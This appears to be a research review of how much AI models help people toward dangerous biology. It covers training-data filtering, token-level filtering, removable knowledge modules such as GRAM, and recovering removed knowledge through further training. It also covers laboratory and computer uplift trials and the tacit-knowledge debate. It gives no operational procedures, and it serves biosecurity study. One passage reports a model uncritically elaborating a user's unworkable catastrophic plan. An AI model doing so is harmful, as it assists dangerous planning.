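O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that depends on a search tool for hazardous facts probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. Their exam fits this argument because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and such a user hardly needed the model. The exam therefore shows that filtered models can answer questions from a text they are given, but it cannot show how much that ability would help someone with a difficult paper, or with a question whose answer is spread over twenty papers.

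The argument is weaker outside the exam, because someone who can search for a document may still fail to find it, recognise that it matters or understand it. A beginner may not know what to search for, and a partially informed attacker may misread a technical result that a model could explain. If the model runs the searches itself, a user who wants the facts doesn't need to have them already. Measuring uplift against a baseline of internet access alone would count the model's help in selecting, reading and explaining documents.

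Still, this help differs from unlocked knowledge because it comes from general abilities that any capable model has. Filtering biology out of one model therefore does little to reduce it. The help is also limited by what has been published or what the user already has. The table lists the cases, including a harder one where no single document contains the answer.

| What the model has | What the user must provide | What the model adds |
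|---|---|---|
| Suppressed knowledge | Enough to undo the suppression | Facts that the user never had |
| No knowledge, but one document contains the answer | The document, or a tool that can find it | Search, reading and explanation |
| No knowledge, and only scattered clues exist | The clues, or a tool that can find them | Inference, which may be wrong |

The reassuring argument is strongest when the user already has the document and weakest when the model has to infer the answer, because then neither the user nor anyone who only runs a search has the facts.

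### Filtering words instead of documents

Scattered clues are also a problem during training, because a document on one subject often contains a few sentences about another. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French because some of the English documents it trained on quoted a line or two of French. A filter that judges whole documents must either discard the English around such a line or keep the French.

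In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. A classifier used context to mark the medical tokens, since a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method left the marked tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

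The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, a model trained with blanks did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. In conversation they sometimes produced fluent nonsense, such as suggesting that dry lips may be a symptom of cancer.

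Filtering by token also held up better under further training. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with blanks needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had unlearned medicine by Li and colleagues' method. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned one. Yet larger models of every kind needed less text to catch up, relative to the computing power spent on their original training, so a defence can improve by one measure of scale while weakening by another.

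One objection to filtering is that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. Models trained with blanks declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. To refuse, a model probably needs only to notice that a subject is unfamiliar, but without knowing the subject, it struggles to tell one forbidden topic from another.

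Even with a finer filter, somebody has to decide what is dangerous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological content into three sets, ranging from a very narrow group of topics with catastrophic potential to a broad range of benign biology. The sets are designed to help developers restrict a tiny fraction of the subject and leave the rest open. Medicine was easier to filter because it is a large field with its own vocabulary, whereas the most dangerous part of biology is small and closely related to useful science.

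### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. To serve them as well, a developer would have to train a second model, which is very expensive at the largest sizes. Some AI researchers therefore train a model on the dangerous subject but confine what it learns to a part of the network that they can delete.

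Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those weights. During training on certain articles with other labels, the researchers switched those weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up, as many as the most strictly filtered model. The method made general learning about 5% to 6% less efficient.

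Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM. They added a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. Training on virology text, for example, always updated the virology module but updated the general weights only some of the time. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject, and leaving it in place keeps the subject available to trusted users. In a model with 800 million weights, they used separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for specialised code.

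Their measure, the compute ratio, compares a model with an ordinary one partway through training:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ its total training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through its training. In a trial with children's stories, both GRAM and filtering scored 0.99 on stories about aliens when the researchers kept that topic. On stories about deadlines, a topic they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. These scores are high for a removed topic because much of predicting any story is knowing ordinary English, which the model learns from the rest of its training text.

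GRAM also matched filtering on the realistic subjects, and it resisted a limited attempt to restore knowledge of them through further training about as well. An unlearning method tested for comparison mostly failed under the same training. With four modules that can each be on or off, GRAM produces sixteen versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering would require sixteen runs.

Removable parts have another advantage when labels are missing, as they usually are in a collection of billions of documents. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels and let every part of the network learn from the unlabelled text. The average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had let the unlabelled hazardous text through. Once a module begins to specialise, similar text seems to change it more than it changes the general weights. Shilov and colleagues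 measured this effect by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. The part of the network that remained learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

In tests from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and on removed subjects both fell further behind an ordinary model as size increased. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so the upper end of the trend is less certain. The measure also compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A person seeking help cares only about that absolute level.

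No one has shown that GRAM works in a commercial product, either. The tests measured how well models predict text, not what they can help someone do, and the researchers do not know how later training in conversation would affect the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, reported in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) that it had not used the method in any production model and was not sure it ever would. It also warned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

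Both methods have to be in place while a model is first learning, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Training on hazardous text changes only a few designated experts, which the developer can remove. The other experts train on general text without the designated ones, and the hazardous knowledge they already have is supposed to decay. As with unlearning, only a comparison with a model that never learned the hazardous knowledge could show whether that knowledge is gone or merely suppressed.

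### What a model can work out for itself

These methods all assume that a model lacks what it has not read, but a strong enough model may infer some of it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could piece together a fact from hints scattered over many training documents. In one of its five tasks, the training text gave distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model worked out that the city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. Such inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complex. Those models are now more than two years old, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models can infer today.

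Models can't infer some facts, however well they reason. A model can identify an unnamed city as Paris from a few of its distances to other cities, but it can't work out the year of one historical event from the years of others, and many results in biology are known only because somebody did the experiment. Filtering should therefore work longest for knowledge that is arbitrary or comes from experiments, and fail soonest for knowledge that follows from textbook principles. Nobody has measured how much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is of each kind, and the answer would settle much of the disagreement about filtering.

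Filtering training data may not remove all dangerous knowledge from biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of one open-weight model, Evo 2, left out the genetic data that worried them most. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson tested the model with a framework called BioRiskEval. Its internal activity could still be used to predict some harmful traits of viruses, about as well as a comparable model without filtering. One plausible reason is that related organisms share much of their biology, so the remaining data carried information about the missing data. But the predictions were poor, with a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects of mutations, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers consider that far too low for reliable misuse.

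In an online discussion of GRAM, someone asked Roland and colleagues whether removing knowledge will still help once models can work it out again. The reply gave two reasons to think so. First, a company that runs a model on its own machines can watch what users feed into it and step in before the model reaches a dangerous conclusion. Second, a model that has to derive an answer from millions of tokens of background uses far more computing power than one that remembers it. The first reason does not apply to open-weight models. The second makes misuse more expensive, but only while computing power remains expensive.

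Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, is more pessimistic about open-weight models. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. He thinks a lasting defence would have to prevent a model both from learning the dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the material. That will take new science, he believes, because scaling up known techniques will not be enough.

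## How much does AI help beginners with biology?

AI helps beginners answer far more biology questions correctly on a computer. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with the internet alone. That trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. According to the trial's records, many participants failed because they chose the wrong materials, a mistake that a better model could prevent.

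### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

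Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a list of materials that included some irrelevant ones. They gave safety training but no instructions, blocked email and messaging, and allowed unlimited attempts. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial did not test safeguards.

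The participants had almost no practical lab skill, but many already knew some biology. About 81% were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from a biological field, so the results may not apply to someone who has never studied science.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

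| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, the task of keeping living cells healthy over several generations. The AI group succeeded more often, about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates this large in its favour about 6% of the time, just above the 5% that researchers usually accept. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and met the 5% threshold. But that comparison is less reliable, because people who kept attending may differ from those who stopped. The researchers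 also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that AI would appear to help with at least one of them by luck.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine people finished all three core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making completion much less likely or more than twice as likely.

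The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit at such low completion rates. If AI doubled the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detecting the effect would still have been 73%.

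The trial provides much stronger evidence against the large effects that many people had expected. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without it and 27% with it. In fact, 4 of the 77 people with AI finished, with a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. Under these conditions, beginners with mid-2025 models were therefore very unlikely to finish at close to the predicted rate. A smaller benefit remains possible, and it could matter if many people tried.

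Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which used the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it covers success on one task, not a whole project. The 1.42 estimate is still the most useful single figure from the trial because it draws on many more successes than the nine completions.

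The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the researchers also compared how far each person got in each task. They estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. With more time, some of the people who got further without finishing might have finished, but others might have stopped at the same difficult step as everyone else.

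By contrast, the task in an earlier pilot was too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, tried a harmless three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and five also had o1, an OpenAI model. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three without AI and four with it. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for two of the three without AI and three of the four with it.

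Those numbers are too small to show that AI helped. If four of the ten participants were going to succeed on the first attempt with or without AI, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. A trial can't easily detect uplift if most people succeed without AI, or if hardly anyone succeeds even with it.

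The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of the AI system, which used video and speech, often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The later version didn't make that mistake, but some of its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that require only a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each, with time limits of up to 13 hours. People with AI access could consult several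 leading models and compare their answers.

Beginners with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, but beginners with AI still failed most of the problems. Several of the tests gave credit only for picking every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones.

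Specialists had taken four of the tests without AI, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical virology problems, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while specialists scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, beginners scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while specialists scored 31.0%. Specialists did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the 25.3% of beginners with AI. But the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had plenty of time. The results do not mean that a beginner with AI can do a specialist's job.

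AI gave no advantage on one of the longer virology problems, where people without it scored 58% and people with it 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups already had the most important scientific paper, so they only had to interpret the information, not find it. As with the open-book exam for filtered models, a model adds less when the user already has the right document. This test was also less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

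### How help gets lost between model and user

AI helped the beginners, but the models often scored higher on their own. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as beginners using models. On a general test of laboratory research skills, models alone scored 60.5% and beginners using models scored 42.2%. The models could give better answers than the beginners obtained or accepted, which is a failure of elicitation. The same happened in the British medical trial, where members of the public did worse than the models they consulted.

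Some of the loss comes from how people judge the models' answers. About 83% of the beginners with AI tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Checking is sensible, but a beginner may reject a correct answer because it looks strange. In this study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But deferring helps only where the model is right more often than the person, and in the rheumatology trial some students gave up a correct diagnosis after a model suggested a wrong one.

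The beginners were also poor at knowing when they were right. When they reported complete confidence, they scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it. Unjustified confidence could lead someone trying to cause harm to waste weeks on a plan that fails, or to make mistakes that endanger themselves or others.

Comparing beginners who used AI with models working alone can exaggerate how much worse the beginners did. Some of the highest model scores came from whichever model did best on a particular test, and a beginner could not have known in advance which one to trust. On the human pathogen test, beginners with AI scored 41.3%, about the same as the models' average of 41.1%. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model, but their score may be inflated because a few participants had found the questions online.

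People in the laboratory trial again varied widely in how they used AI. Some hardly used it, while others exchanged as many as 1.4 million tokens. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a problem. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success in cell culture, so telling people to use AI more might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

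In an account published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors describes such trials as a combined measure of what a model can do and how well people can use it. Both may improve. People may become better at asking questions, and other companies may build tools that do some of the asking for them. A trial held soon after a model's release could therefore underestimate what the same model will enable a year later.

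### Why high test scores did not predict laboratory success

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. But in the laboratory trial, where o3 was one of the models used, people who had access to it for eight weeks were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people who did not.

One reason is that specialists usually write the questions in these tests, using precise terms and including the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter, or what to ask next when an answer fails. The test gives the model a well-posed problem, but working out how to pose it can be a large part of the work.

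A test may also measure a skill that only resembles the one a user needs. The biochemist Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can find errors planted in published procedures will not necessarily help someone work out why a real experiment failed. A planted error is always visible in the text, but a failed experiment may have several causes, and the user may not have noticed the one that matters.

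Developers have begun to test models on messier problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. The new benchmark should predict a model's usefulness in a laboratory better than a quiz. But it tests AI agents, so it doesn't measure how much of their ability a beginner could use.

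### Where the participants went wrong

The low completion rates could mean that beginners lacked practical skill, or that they had poor advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND tried to separate these explanations by studying the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. They expected models to be especially useful here, because participants could make this choice entirely on a computer.

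According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if 44 people had chosen the right materials and then failed in the lab, which would make lack of practical skill the main obstacle.

But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified all 60 by what each had used in their last attempt.

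| Stage of the assembly task | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people reached the practical work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original classification counted 56 people with workable plans, which would have made the success rate 21%.

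The change is clearest in the failures. Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 17 never requested materials, 27 used the wrong components and 4 used the wrong method. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed. Practical difficulty had seemed to explain 44 failures, but in the new count only 17 are clearly due to it. Nearly half of the failures involved a wrong choice of components or method, which a person could have corrected without touching any equipment.

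The researchers treat 41% as an upper estimate because people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Some people may also have chosen wrongly because they misunderstood good advice or described the problem badly. But the models often gave incorrect advice in the conversations, and Hong and colleagues had also found that they frequently recommended the wrong materials. The funnel shows where people with AI failed, but it doesn't measure how much AI helped them, because it doesn't include people without AI. The relevant comparison for that is still 16% success with AI against 18% without it.

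The distinction matters for forecasting because a better chatbot can stop recommending the wrong components but may do little to improve a beginner's manual technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly worded questions. Beginners are the most likely to ask such questions, so a model that can work out what they mean should reduce the loss in elicitation without requiring them to learn anything.

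If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right components and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the assembly task instead of 12, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the people who chose wrongly were as capable at lab work as those who chose correctly. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Even so, the trial's small effect is only weak evidence that current models would have a small effect.

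Repeating the trial could answer this, but such trials are slow. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. METR recommends running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do. It considers this schedule suitable only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and not for open-weight models, where the result would come too late.

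### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Even perfect advice might not be enough if the work depends on tacit knowledge. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of weapons programmes that it does. One Soviet facility received samples and extensive written procedures for a weapon designed at another institute, but needed five years to produce it. Its staff overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years of experiments.

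On this view, written instructions are always incomplete, because experts are not aware of everything they do. Some knowledge is also spread across a team, so no single member could write it down, and it is lost when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes such knowledge harder to acquire by keeping people from colleagues who might teach them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not remove these obstacles, because beginners cannot recognise its errors, and even flawless instructions have to be adapted to the place where someone uses them. Turning a biological agent into a weapon also involves further stages, each requiring different skills.

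In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes a similar case from everyday laboratory work, which people learn by failing repeatedly under experienced supervision. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and its own scientists, but it carried out a biological attack that harmed nobody because its members lacked experience of that particular work at several stages. Olvera accepts that the barrier may not last. Even the most sceptical specialists interviewed for the essay expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make such expertise transferable.

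The opposing case starts from the objection that "tacit knowledge" covers too many different things. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, place laboratory skills on a spectrum. They estimate that simple manual techniques take a beginner days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that following a procedure reliably and recognising common faults take weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Treating these as one barrier makes the easier skills seem as hard to learn as the hardest.

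Jia and colleagues point out that about 131,500 people earned degrees in biology and related sciences in the United States in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. Most importantly, they claim that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If so, expert judgement could offer little protection even if it is very hard to acquire.

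*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that language models can put into words the things that make a technical project succeed, and that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create false confidence. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult practical work, but it involved chemistry rather than biology, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

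The laboratory trial partly supports both views. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners with only the internet managed it within eight weeks, as Jia and colleagues would predict. However, only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the right materials. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, so it cannot show whether AI would help with them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers these among the hardest things to do.

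The historical evidence has limits. The Soviet programme was trying to manufacture weapons on an industrial scale, and a lone attacker might attempt something much smaller. Its scientists also couldn't describe a failed experiment to an AI and get an immediate reply. A reader of Olvera's essay who has worked with DNA objected that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent and that most routine work does not require so much manual skill. But the cases are still evidence against assuming that good instructions are enough, because those scientists had far more training than the beginners in the trial.

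The two sides disagree mainly about which skills a dangerous outcome requires, and no ethical experiment can test that directly. They also disagree about how much it matters that beginners cannot judge the advice they get. The reanalysis supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on this second point, since many participants acted on bad choices without noticing. But beginners' poor judgment protects people only as long as the advice is wrong, and models are improving.

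The remaining errors matter more in long projects. Suppose a project requires 20 separate choices, a model gives the right advice on each one 95% of the time, and the user follows it without question. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 82%. If a user of the first model could catch and correct half of its errors, the chance would be about 60%.

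## Do people with some training gain more than beginners?

People trained in biology get further with AI than beginners do, but no trial has shown that AI improves their performance more than it improves beginners'. On written tasks, the newest models seem to narrow the gap between specialists and other biologists. Training should matter most in the laboratory, where no one has yet tested whether trained people gain more from AI than beginners do.

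### The first trials

In an early comparison, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Some people in each group had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. Graders scored their answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts also gained more in completeness, 0.82 points against 0.41.

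The evidence that experts gained more from AI than students is weaker than the evidence that experts gained at all, which was not statistically significant. The experts' accuracy gain was 0.88 points, but the difference between the two groups' gains was only 0.63 points, and a difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either. If scores varied about equally in both groups, the evidence that experts gained more than students is about half as strong as the evidence for the experts' own gain.

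RAND ran a similar exercise, in which experts, students and novices planned attacks on paper. According to Chan and colleagues, RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a language model and plans written without one. One of the two models slightly raised the average score and the other slightly lowered it. RAND's result partly reflects refusals, because its participants used public versions that often refused to help, while OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. Both studies used models that are now about three years old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

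### Biologists with newer models

More recent evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a trial with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. The model ran without its usual safeguards. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

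| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. One review gives average scores of 0.64 and 0.37 out of 1, a ratio of about 1.7, but reports differ on the control group's score, so the ratio is uncertain. The review's count of 33 participants includes the ten who used Opus 4.6 and five attempts by the model alone, so the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet involved 18 people.

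None of the protocols was complete. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two people's protocols had at least four. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. It also warned that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

In the last row of the table, the model working alone made about as few critical mistakes as biologists who used it, so their doctorates added little to the average protocol. A beginner who gave the model the task might have obtained a document of similar quality, though five attempts are too few to establish this. The beginner would also have been less able than a biologist to find the three to five critical failures in each document.

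In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. By contrast, specialists in fields such as virology and weapons defence consistently produced largely feasible plans with the model's help.

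Specialists got further, but that contrast doesn't show that the model helped them more. Anthropic accepts that such specialists can devise credible plans without AI, and the trial with ten biologists had no control group, so neither exercise measured uplift.

Anthropic also asked the specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, meaning its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several independently concluded that the model helped most where they knew least. One cautioned that people may be worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field. If so, such ratings would exaggerate how much the model helps less knowledgeable users.

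### Specialists and generalists

Two later exercises tested whether AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge. In the first, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, six biologists with doctorates planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Each worked with a partner skilled in using language models, and all six teams used Claude Mythos 5.

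Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the ranking is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation but is not strong evidence that generalists do better. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But no team tried it without AI, so the exercise cannot show how far apart the two groups would have been without it.

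Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September. This time, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems and suggesting alternatives. For example, they spotted a trade-off that was missing from the model's answers.

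Across both exercises, the difference between specialists and generalists was small. But the generalists were far from beginners, as they had doctorates in microbiology and each had a partner whose only job was to get good work out of the model. Training may work as a threshold, where a person needs enough to understand the task and question the answers, and further specialisation then adds less. The exercises are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because every team had biological training.

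The chemistry results differ. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was more useful on scientific tasks when the user had more expertise, although people without expertise also did significantly better with it than a control group that had only the internet. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored its help at 0. With panels this small, the result can depend as much on which experts are chosen as on which model is tested.

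In a review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to run larger tests with people and to conduct independent risk assessments. Both would help answer this question. Anthropic designs these trials, chooses what to publish and decides whether the results justify a release. It has still published results that reflect badly on its models, including the dangerous mistakes they make.

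### When training multiplies the help

People with some training might gain more than beginners because they ask better questions and notice more mistakes, but they might also gain less because they have less to learn. Which effect is larger depends on what the model can supply.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose repairing an old clock takes both the right method and the skill to carry it out, and the chance of success is the product of the chances of having each. A beginner finds the right method 20% of the time and can carry it out 10% of the time. An AI model suggests the right method 80% of the time, and an expert uses its suggestion only when it improves on what the expert already knows.

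| | Finds the right method alone | Can carry it out | Success alone | Success with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Partly trained | 50% | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Expert | 95% | 90% | 86% | 86% |

The partly trained person gains 18 percentage points, the beginner 6 and the expert none. Advice helps most when a person knows enough to act on it but still needs it. An expert who always followed the model's advice would do worse than they would alone, because the advice is wrong more often than the expert's own choice.

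Beginners gain more than partly trained people if the AI can also do the work. If it suggested the right method 80% of the time and carried it out successfully 80% of the time, anybody could succeed 64% of the time. The beginner would gain 62 percentage points and the partly trained person 34, because training would make much of the help redundant.

This may explain why the results look inconsistent. A model can write a protocol from beginning to end, and on that task biologists did no better than the model alone, while generalists came close to specialists. Laboratory work still depends on a person's hands and judgement, so advice should help trained people more. The example is too simple to predict the size of either effect, but it gives a reason not to apply results from one kind of task to the other.

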